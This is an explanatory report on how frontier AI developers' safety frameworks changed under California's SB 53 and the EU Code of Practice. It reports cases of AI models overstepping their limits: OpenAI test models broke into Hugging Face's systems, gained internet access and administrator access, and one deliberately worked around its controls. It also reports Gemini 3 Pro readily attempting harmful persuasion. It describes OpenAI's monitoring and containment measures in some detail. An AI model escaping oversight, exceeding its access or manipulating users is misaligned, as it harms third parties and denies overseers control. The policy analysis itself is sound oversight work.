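Changes in the compliance document have tended to follow changes in the voluntary policy. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the voluntary policy's definition of automated research to clarify that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Sixteen days later it changed the compliance document to match. A June update to the compliance document had likewise added revisions that Anthropic made to the voluntary policy in the spring. This pattern suggests that Anthropic bases the thresholds in its compliance document more on its own thinking about risk than on legal drafting. Anthropic can also change a legally enforceable threshold whenever it changes its mind, as long as it publishes the new text and a reason.

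Lawyers had more influence on the clause about revisions. Zhu found that its promise to justify material updates within 30 days follows SB 53 almost word for word. The clause also adds a changelog, which the EU Code requires but California does not.

Anthropic has issued four versions of the compliance document, which the state can enforce, in December 2025 and in March, June and July 2026. By the time Zhu collected the texts, Anthropic had removed the first three from the website that hosts them, so readers could see the company's description of each change but could not check it against the old wording. In the March entry, for instance, Anthropic said it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories to fit its evolving view of the threats, but not whether the new tiers were stricter or looser. Changes to the voluntary policy are easier for the public to check, because Anthropic keeps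 old versions online and has published most of its revisions as redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report on a new model for writing software. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier release. The rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it first published in 2023. A model rated High removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

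OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating as a precaution. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks against a simulated network. On the web applications it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating. The simulated network had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, so OpenAI did not regard these results as proof that the model was capable enough for the rating. But it could no longer rule that out, and it switched on safeguards meant to stop hackers from misusing the model.

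The Midas Project argued that a High rating also required safeguards to prevent the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If that is true, the company violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

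OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

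Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. SB 53 would have let the company amend the framework first.

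OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because imperfect tests had not revealed it. In the same report, it described the model as suited to "long-running tasks" and able to make coherent progress "across long horizons". A model can work on a long task under a user's direction without being autonomous, so these descriptions do not settle whether this one was, but they make the more cautious reading look reasonable. Only OpenAI could choose between the readings before the release.

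The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, still complained that nobody was making AI companies follow their own rules. The office could investigate the case for months without the public knowing. Without a public decision, other developers cannot tell whether a court would accept a company's interpretation of its own badly worded promise.

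### Whether enforcement rewards vaguer promises

In May 2026 OpenAI adopted the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) presents the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document describes its second tier of cyber risk in nearly the same words as the old High rating, but it specifies no safeguards against misalignment for that tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for each model and commits not to deploy a model if its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If this had been OpenAI's legal framework in February, the Midas Project would have had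 to argue that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", which is much harder to prove than a missing safeguard.

Critics of SB 53 expect this result. A precise promise gives the attorney general something to check, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher concludes that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest version. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for the new document. The European AI Office was about to gain enforcement powers, and a single text could serve both Europe and California. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, which leaves some room to argue that the older promises still count.

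xAI's framework lost a specific limit. In August 2025 the company set a rule against deploying any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. No law then penalised a broken framework. The limit survived in the version of 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In June 2026, as Zhu shows, xAI replaced it with unspecified criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company that had found its number inconvenient removed it within six months of the number becoming enforceable.

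Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have reduced a voluntary practice to the legal minimum. Holding these discussions less often matters much less than lacking a safeguard, but few companies state so openly that they changed a practice because of a rule.

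There is also good reason to doubt that SB 53 is the main cause of vague promises, since companies were loosening their wording before it became law. In October 2024 Anthropic removed several fixed requirements from its policy. One had specified how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's full abilities, and another had required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed a threshold for AI that accelerates research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new text referred only to "historical rates". SB 53 was then awaiting the governor's signature, so DeepMind may have been preparing for it, but that wouldn't explain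 Anthropic's changes a year earlier.

The largest retreat also involved a commitment that the law did not enforce. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it dropped its promise to pause, for the reasons Karnofsky gave. By then the company had a separate compliance document, so it could have kept the promise in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for breaking its legal framework.

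The size of the fine also weakens the critics' argument. Gallagher argues that a fine of $1 million per violation will hardly deter OpenAI, which investors value at $730 billion. If the fine is too small to make a company keep its promises, it is probably too small to make the company rewrite them. Companies may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, but they also face bad publicity when they are accused of breaking voluntary promises.

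A loosely worded commitment can still support a specific complaint. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. The Midas Project asked for the new evaluations. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, and then that it had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Because the test scores were public, Google would have struggled to call the increase immaterial.

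The evidence best supports a limited version of the critics' argument. SB 53 gives companies a reason to leave precise promises out of the document that the state enforces, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now put their more detailed promises in separate, voluntary documents. The public is no worse off than in 2025, when California could enforce neither kind of document, unless companies start treating the legal document as sufficient and let the voluntary ones weaken.

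The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers the law's openness a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules but does not want companies to write them either. An independent board of experts sets American accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. No similar body exists for AI yet, but one would remove the incentive to be vague, since a company could not reduce its duties by rewording its own promises. Anthropic similarly recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

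### Dropping a promise in public

Anthropic defended SB 53 on different grounds when it published its compliance document. It said the law makes existing transparency practices mandatory, so companies cannot drop them "quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. This is a modest claim, since a company can still weaken its framework if it does so openly.

Meta's April 2026 revision roughly fits this argument. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model with a "high" risk rating, while the new one allows release if mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog, so anyone who objects can see what changed. Meta might have explained the change without a law, but SB 53 gave it less choice about doing so.

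Anthropic also announced its own largest change, the end of its promise to pause, and explained it at length. SB 53 had little to do with this disclosure, because the promise was in the voluntary policy, which the statute's revision duty did not cover. Other changes in the same revision were not mentioned, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The old policy also included plans for independent checks of Anthropic's security work, sample audits of its controls, and attacks by well-known experts. Zhu traces these plans to a general passage in the compliance document, under which Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. That promise is enforceable by California but lacks most of the earlier detail.

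xAI's revision of June 2026 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from the company, although SB 53 had been in force for six months. The statute requires a justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term, so xAI might argue that it owed none. Removing the only numerical limit on a model's dishonesty would seem material to most readers.

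A company can obey the law and still justify a revision in general terms, leaving readers to work out which promises it weakened. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would meet most of this need with almost no effort, because software can produce one automatically.

### How far the law explains each company's conduct

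The first frameworks came before SB 53, but neither company had compliance documents until after it passed, so the timing links only those documents to the law. The law had little to do with OpenAI's cyber rating in February, because it does not require developers to treat a capability as present when they cannot rule it out. By then, however, OpenAI could have been fined for ignoring its own framework.

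The wording of the compliance documents suggests that lawyers shaped them. OpenAI's new framework adopts SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, along with the statute's list of crimes a model might commit on its own. Much as Anthropic does, OpenAI promises a changelog and justifications within 30 days. It puts its legal department in charge of updates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the voluntary policy propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them. Both companies allow their voluntary policies to define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

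OpenAI also makes two promises for the EU that it does not make for California. It will update its safety report for a model subject to the EU AI Act if it has reason to think the model's risks are no longer acceptable, and it will write a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it is not following the EU Code. This is good evidence that the law determines these particular procedures, though OpenAI may in practice update its reports everywhere. Anthropic's documents contain a smaller sign of the same influence. Its compliance document has tiers for manipulation, which the EU Code covers and SB 53 does not, but its voluntary policy has no threshold for it.

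Anthropic provides more evidence of safety work that the law does not require. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines at length whether its models might sabotage the company's work from within, and describes how the company monitors their internal use. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of a target it had no legal duty to meet. The system was meant to find ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme.

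OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. It kept the Preparedness Framework after creating a substitute for legal compliance, and it took precautions against hackers on uncertain evidence. But when the framework could be read as requiring more safeguards against the model itself, OpenAI chose the reading that required less.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No American state requires such a pause, including California under SB 53. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, although its policy still said that it would "strongly consider" pausing if the risks called for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation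 and presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps towards them, so the pause may also have been meant to shape the next law.

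## OpenAI's monitoring of models in training, adopted before any law required it

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the following weeks, OpenAI halted part of its training and began to monitor much more of what its models did, although no statute required either. Both steps were expensive, so they are better evidence of the company's own judgement than a published policy would be. But OpenAI mostly acted only after something had gone wrong.

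### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each job before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point.

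OpenAI was already monitoring its main training runs and the coding agents its staff used, but not every job in which a model used tools. It wasn't monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The new system starts with small detectors that examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which review the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. The company now requires this monitoring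 whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to get its output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" exaggerates the amount, because monitored inference is only part of a company's computing. If, for example, a company used 100 units of computing to run the models it monitors and 300 on everything else, monitoring would add about 20 units, or 5 per cent of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* likewise describes a fifth of a computing cluster. It also reports OpenAI's assurance that customers will not pay for the monitoring directly. The delays may have cost more than the computing, though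 OpenAI has put no figure on them.

OpenAI attributed the changes both to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model with no part in the July events, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. A Critical model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools.

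OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The restrictions on Astra therefore followed a test result and an existing company rule, while the freeze in July followed an intrusion.

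### The second pause and the November account

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller description of its safeguards during research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one of these stages to the next. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It trains models without live internet access and looks for weak points by having teams of its own models try to break out.

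The account also describes a second pause. On 20 September, monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

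That was a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. But two and a half hours is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August for resolving its most serious alerts. The company says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, and that the work pauses automatically if an internet connection is detected. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system gives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

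Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. The company took a step towards outside checking on 16 November, when it named four organisations that would assess its work from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers.

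### Why OpenAI did not have to report the incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", but the state said the July intrusion did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, which comes closest to what happened in July, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

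The gap therefore depends as much on the type of harm as on the stage of development. If a model already on sale broke into a company's computers and copied confidential files, the developer would not necessarily have to report that either.

European law was less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But the exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, which arguably include a test that reaches another company's servers. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which covers risks throughout a model's life.

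Even if the duty applied to the model, the intrusion might not have counted as a "serious incident". The Act's definition includes death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Unauthorised access to a technology company's data does not fit easily into any of these. The AI Office could not have enforced the duty in July anyway, because its powers began on 2 August.

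OpenAI itself disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, since early in its response, and by the end of the month METR and the research group Redwood Research were also assessing how the models had behaved. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it, which weakens the disclosure as evidence of openness. The policy OpenAI described in November is stronger evidence, because it lets any employee propose an incident for publication and applies even where nobody was harmed. If staff disagree about publishing, though, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

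California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was not satisfied with what OpenAI disclosed and sued the company on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If a reporting duty had covered this case, the state would within days have received at least some of the information he sought, without going to court.

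### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by extending SB 53 to models during training and evaluation. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to watch models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

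The request came ten days before California's deadline for passing bills that year, and the next legislature was not due to meet until 7 December. Since then, no legislature appears to have extended a reporting law to models in training. The Senate draft from September, which would let federal officials block unsafe models, has not become law.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. Unlike SB 53, that bill had several duties, including being able to shut a model down, that would have applied before training began. They might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had safeguards in July and misjudged which models needed them.

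### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a risk or safety practice and the start of a legal duty that covers it. The lag was a little over two years for safety frameworks, and no legal duty yet covers OpenAI's newer measures.

| Practice | Early example | Legal duty | Lag by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | September 2023, Anthropic | 1 January 2026, SB 53 | About 27 months |
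| Giving vetted users wider access to cyber-capable models | February 2026, OpenAI | No specific duty | 10 months so far |
| Disclosing a break-in by a model under test | July 2026, OpenAI | Not covered by SB 53; unclear in the EU | 5 months so far |
| Monitoring advanced models whenever they use tools in training | August 2026, OpenAI | No specific duty | 4 months so far |

How far the law and OpenAI are behind depends on the date you count from. The attorney general points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Counting from those warnings, both are much further behind than the table suggests.

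Some delay is useful because legislators can see which practices work before requiring them, but a law that copies existing practice also copies its gaps. Companies had written about dangers during development well before 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to test models during training and to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. SB 53 also covers internal use, but a developer that chooses its own safeguards could comply without monitoring every training job.

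OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap, because it required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The research model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. The framework therefore probably left staff to decide how closely to monitor the research model.

OpenAI corrected its rules much faster than a legislature could, though a company can also abandon such a practice just as quickly. By 18 August it had made monitoring compulsory and announced that it would revise the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described a full "safety case", the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear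 industries use, as a distant goal.

### Restricting access to models that can hack

OpenAI took another measure that no law required, this time before any public disaster. On 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that prompted the Midas Project's complaint, it started a pilot programme that gives security specialists wider access once they verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the programme is meant to address a problem with requests to find vulnerabilities in code, which might come from the code's owner, who wants to repair them, or from a thief. A filter that checks only the request has to either block both or help both.

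Under the programme, ordinary users get a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated systems monitor for suspicious activity. Vetted users face fewer obstacles in defensive work, and a smaller, invited group can ask for more capable or more permissive models. They still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

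By December 2025, developers already had to apply to use Aardvark, OpenAI's tool for finding security flaws (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Anthropic gave Mythos a limited release in April 2026. OpenAI now runs vetted-access programmes called Daybreak, for cyber defence, and Rosalind, for the life sciences.

OpenAI reasoned that other developers would soon offer similar models, including some that anyone could download, so defenders should get a head start. It made the same case in an April policy paper, which predicted that these capabilities would not stay limited to a few American companies for long. If that is right, restricting access delays attackers but can't keep the capability from them permanently.

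OpenAI's framework promised adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated High, and SB 53 made it risky to break that promise. But the law did not require OpenAI to check identities. The company also had a commercial reason to check them, because filters strict enough for the general public annoy security professionals, who are valuable customers. Vetting lets OpenAI serve them without loosening the filters for everyone.

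### Acting before the law and after the harm

These measures support the view that developers learn of dangers before legislators do and can act sooner. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced restrictions the next day. No legislator could have written a rule for that model in time. Most of the knowledge needed to choose the safeguards was also inside the company, including its test results and the weaknesses of its research systems.

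But the July incident shows that a company can have the knowledge and still not use it. OpenAI had the means to monitor models in training and had warned of the danger for years. It conceded in its technical report on the incident that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted to losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. No court has yet tested his claim that the company put growth ahead of safety, but OpenAI's own admissions show that it waited too long.

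OpenAI has sometimes acted before others were harmed. The restrictions on Astra and the trusted-access programme were both based on an assessment of what a model might do. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model and rebuilt its monitoring after the model deliberately worked around its controls. Still, the broad and costly extension of monitoring came after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even the Astra decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed that incident, so it is hard to know whether the company would have been as cautious in June.

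Other pressures were growing too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) placed the August changes in a period of increased scrutiny of all the leading developers. The attorney general's lawsuit can't have caused those changes, because he filed it three months later, but fear of such a suit might have. OpenAI named its outside assessors on the day he sued and published its account of its safeguards two days later. Both probably took more than two days to prepare, though his investigation may have influenced them.

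The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI understood the risk before July but underestimated how soon it would arrive, and so did not think wider monitoring was justified yet. A legal duty could have helped by requiring that monitoring earlier, even if legislators knew less about the technology. The duty would have had to be broad, such as a requirement to contain and monitor any model able to attack outside systems. A rule limited to models the company had already rated Critical would not have covered the model involved, because it did not yet have that rating.

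OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 that would require monitoring may suggest that it sincerely believes monitoring is valuable, but a company may also want a law in order to bind its rivals. OpenAI was delaying its own models and paying for monitoring while Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A general rule would impose some of the same burdens on competitors. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further and urged governments to set security requirements for developers, for companies that host or sell access to models, and for users.

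Wanting to bind rivals doesn't make the rule a bad one. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. As in the model by Laufer and colleagues, a company may be willing to invest more in safety if the law stops others from investing less. Monitoring is a continuing expense, so if OpenAI thought it useless, it would be better off dropping it than making rivals pay for it too, unless it felt that public opinion or the courts left it no choice.

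The details of OpenAI's request are further reason for suspicion. The company asked California to require monitoring it had already introduced, so the new duty would cost it little extra. It also narrowly defined the incidents to watch for as threats to a third party's confidential information. The attorney general says that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, and the definition might not cover an attack of that kind.

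## Testing for manipulation, which Europe requires and California does not

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, shows that California's SB 53 covers three of the four risks named in the EU Code of Practice and leaves out harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are subject to both sets of rules, so their work on manipulation may show how a company treats a risk that only one of its regulators asks about.

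OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", such as using a model to run a covert influence campaign or interfere with an election. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must test a model for this risk before a major release, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with risk tiers they set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do.

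CSET points out that training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to build a separate one to avoid the EU's rules. Californians therefore use the same models that companies test to meet those rules. If the Code has had an effect, it should show up in what companies changed after the Code was published, or in differences between the documents they write to comply with the law and the ones they publish voluntarily.

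### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI promised to track this risk in 2023, before any of these rules existed. Its first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Similar frameworks at other companies left persuasion out, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong.

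On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and it must have a plausible path to harm that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones persuasion failed. The definition of severe harm would exclude much persuasion, since a campaign that swings an election might not injure anyone.

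OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continued to look for influence operations among its users. But it dropped its commitment to measure persuasion before each major release and to prepare safeguards in case a model became too persuasive.

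Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that he was glad to see the framework updated and that the work "wasn't strictly required" (Fortune, 2025). Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. OpenAI at least announced its change to the framework and gave reasons.

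The LessWrong commentary criticizes OpenAI for not even putting persuasion on its "research category" list. OpenAI had just created this second list for risks that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there and promised to develop better tests for the risks on the list. If the main problem had been that persuasion is hard to measure, the list would have been the obvious place for it. OpenAI more likely thought the harm was too small, too slow or too familiar to count.

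### Manipulation in the compliance documents

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI signed it. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* presented the signature as reinforcing safety measures the company had pioneered, including the Preparedness Framework of 2023. By then the framework no longer covered manipulation, one of the Code's four risks.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again on 28 May 2026, when it published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The document sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It gives manipulation only a short paragraph, which describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess this one. It believes that monitoring a model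 after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. This is close to its position of April 2025, although the topic now appears under a heading taken from the Code.

This falls short of the Code as CSET describes it, because signatories should have tests and predefined tiers for each of the four risks. But the public document is only a summary, and the Code lets signatories keep much of the detail confidential, so OpenAI may have run tests it has not published. The AI Office could also ask for more, since the *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act.

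Anthropic likewise sets tiers for manipulation only in its compliance document. It is also discouraging that xAI removed its numerical limit on lying, although lying is not quite the same as manipulation, since a model can exploit someone's fears without saying anything false.

### Google's experiments

On 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code came out, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a company representative said Google had developed new tests for this.

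The results for one model appeared that November in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Researchers recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and could use manipulative techniques to do so. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers recorded everyone's opinion before and after, and asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

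On most measures, the chatbots influenced people more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro did not influence people significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were well below the level at which Google would examine the risk further.

A separate test measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate a user, played by another chatbot, who had to make a decision. The model used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help the user decide. Outside testers also sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few of its answers overtly harmful.

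In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled from the older model to the newer one in Google's comparison. Google's sample was too small to tell whether the increase was real. Suppose, for example, that 200 people talk to each model, and 10 donate after talking to the old one and 20 after the new one. Donations have doubled, but the difference just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation of Google's figures is that Gemini 3 Pro really was more persuasive.

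Because the model stayed below the threshold, Google's framework did not require new safeguards against manipulation. The company said only that it would keep monitoring the behaviour and "explore additional mitigations". The threshold was still exploratory in the April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

### How willing the models were to persuade

Kowal and colleagues, who published their work through the research organisation FAR.AI, tested behaviour directly by telling models to persuade a user of something and counting how often they tried. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to recruitment for terrorism. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

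By February 2026 the companies' results had diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of something clearly harmful, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, up from 35 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original prompt described the exercise as research and told the model to argue as if its life depended on it, but Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75 per cent of the time when those lines were removed. Its compliance also varied with how long it was set to reason, from about 90 per cent of cases with brief reasoning to about 25 per cent with lengthy reasoning.

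The company with a formal threshold and a published human study released the model most prone to harmful behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such threshold in their voluntary policies, yet their models behaved much better. Because all three companies had signed the same Code, it can't explain the difference.

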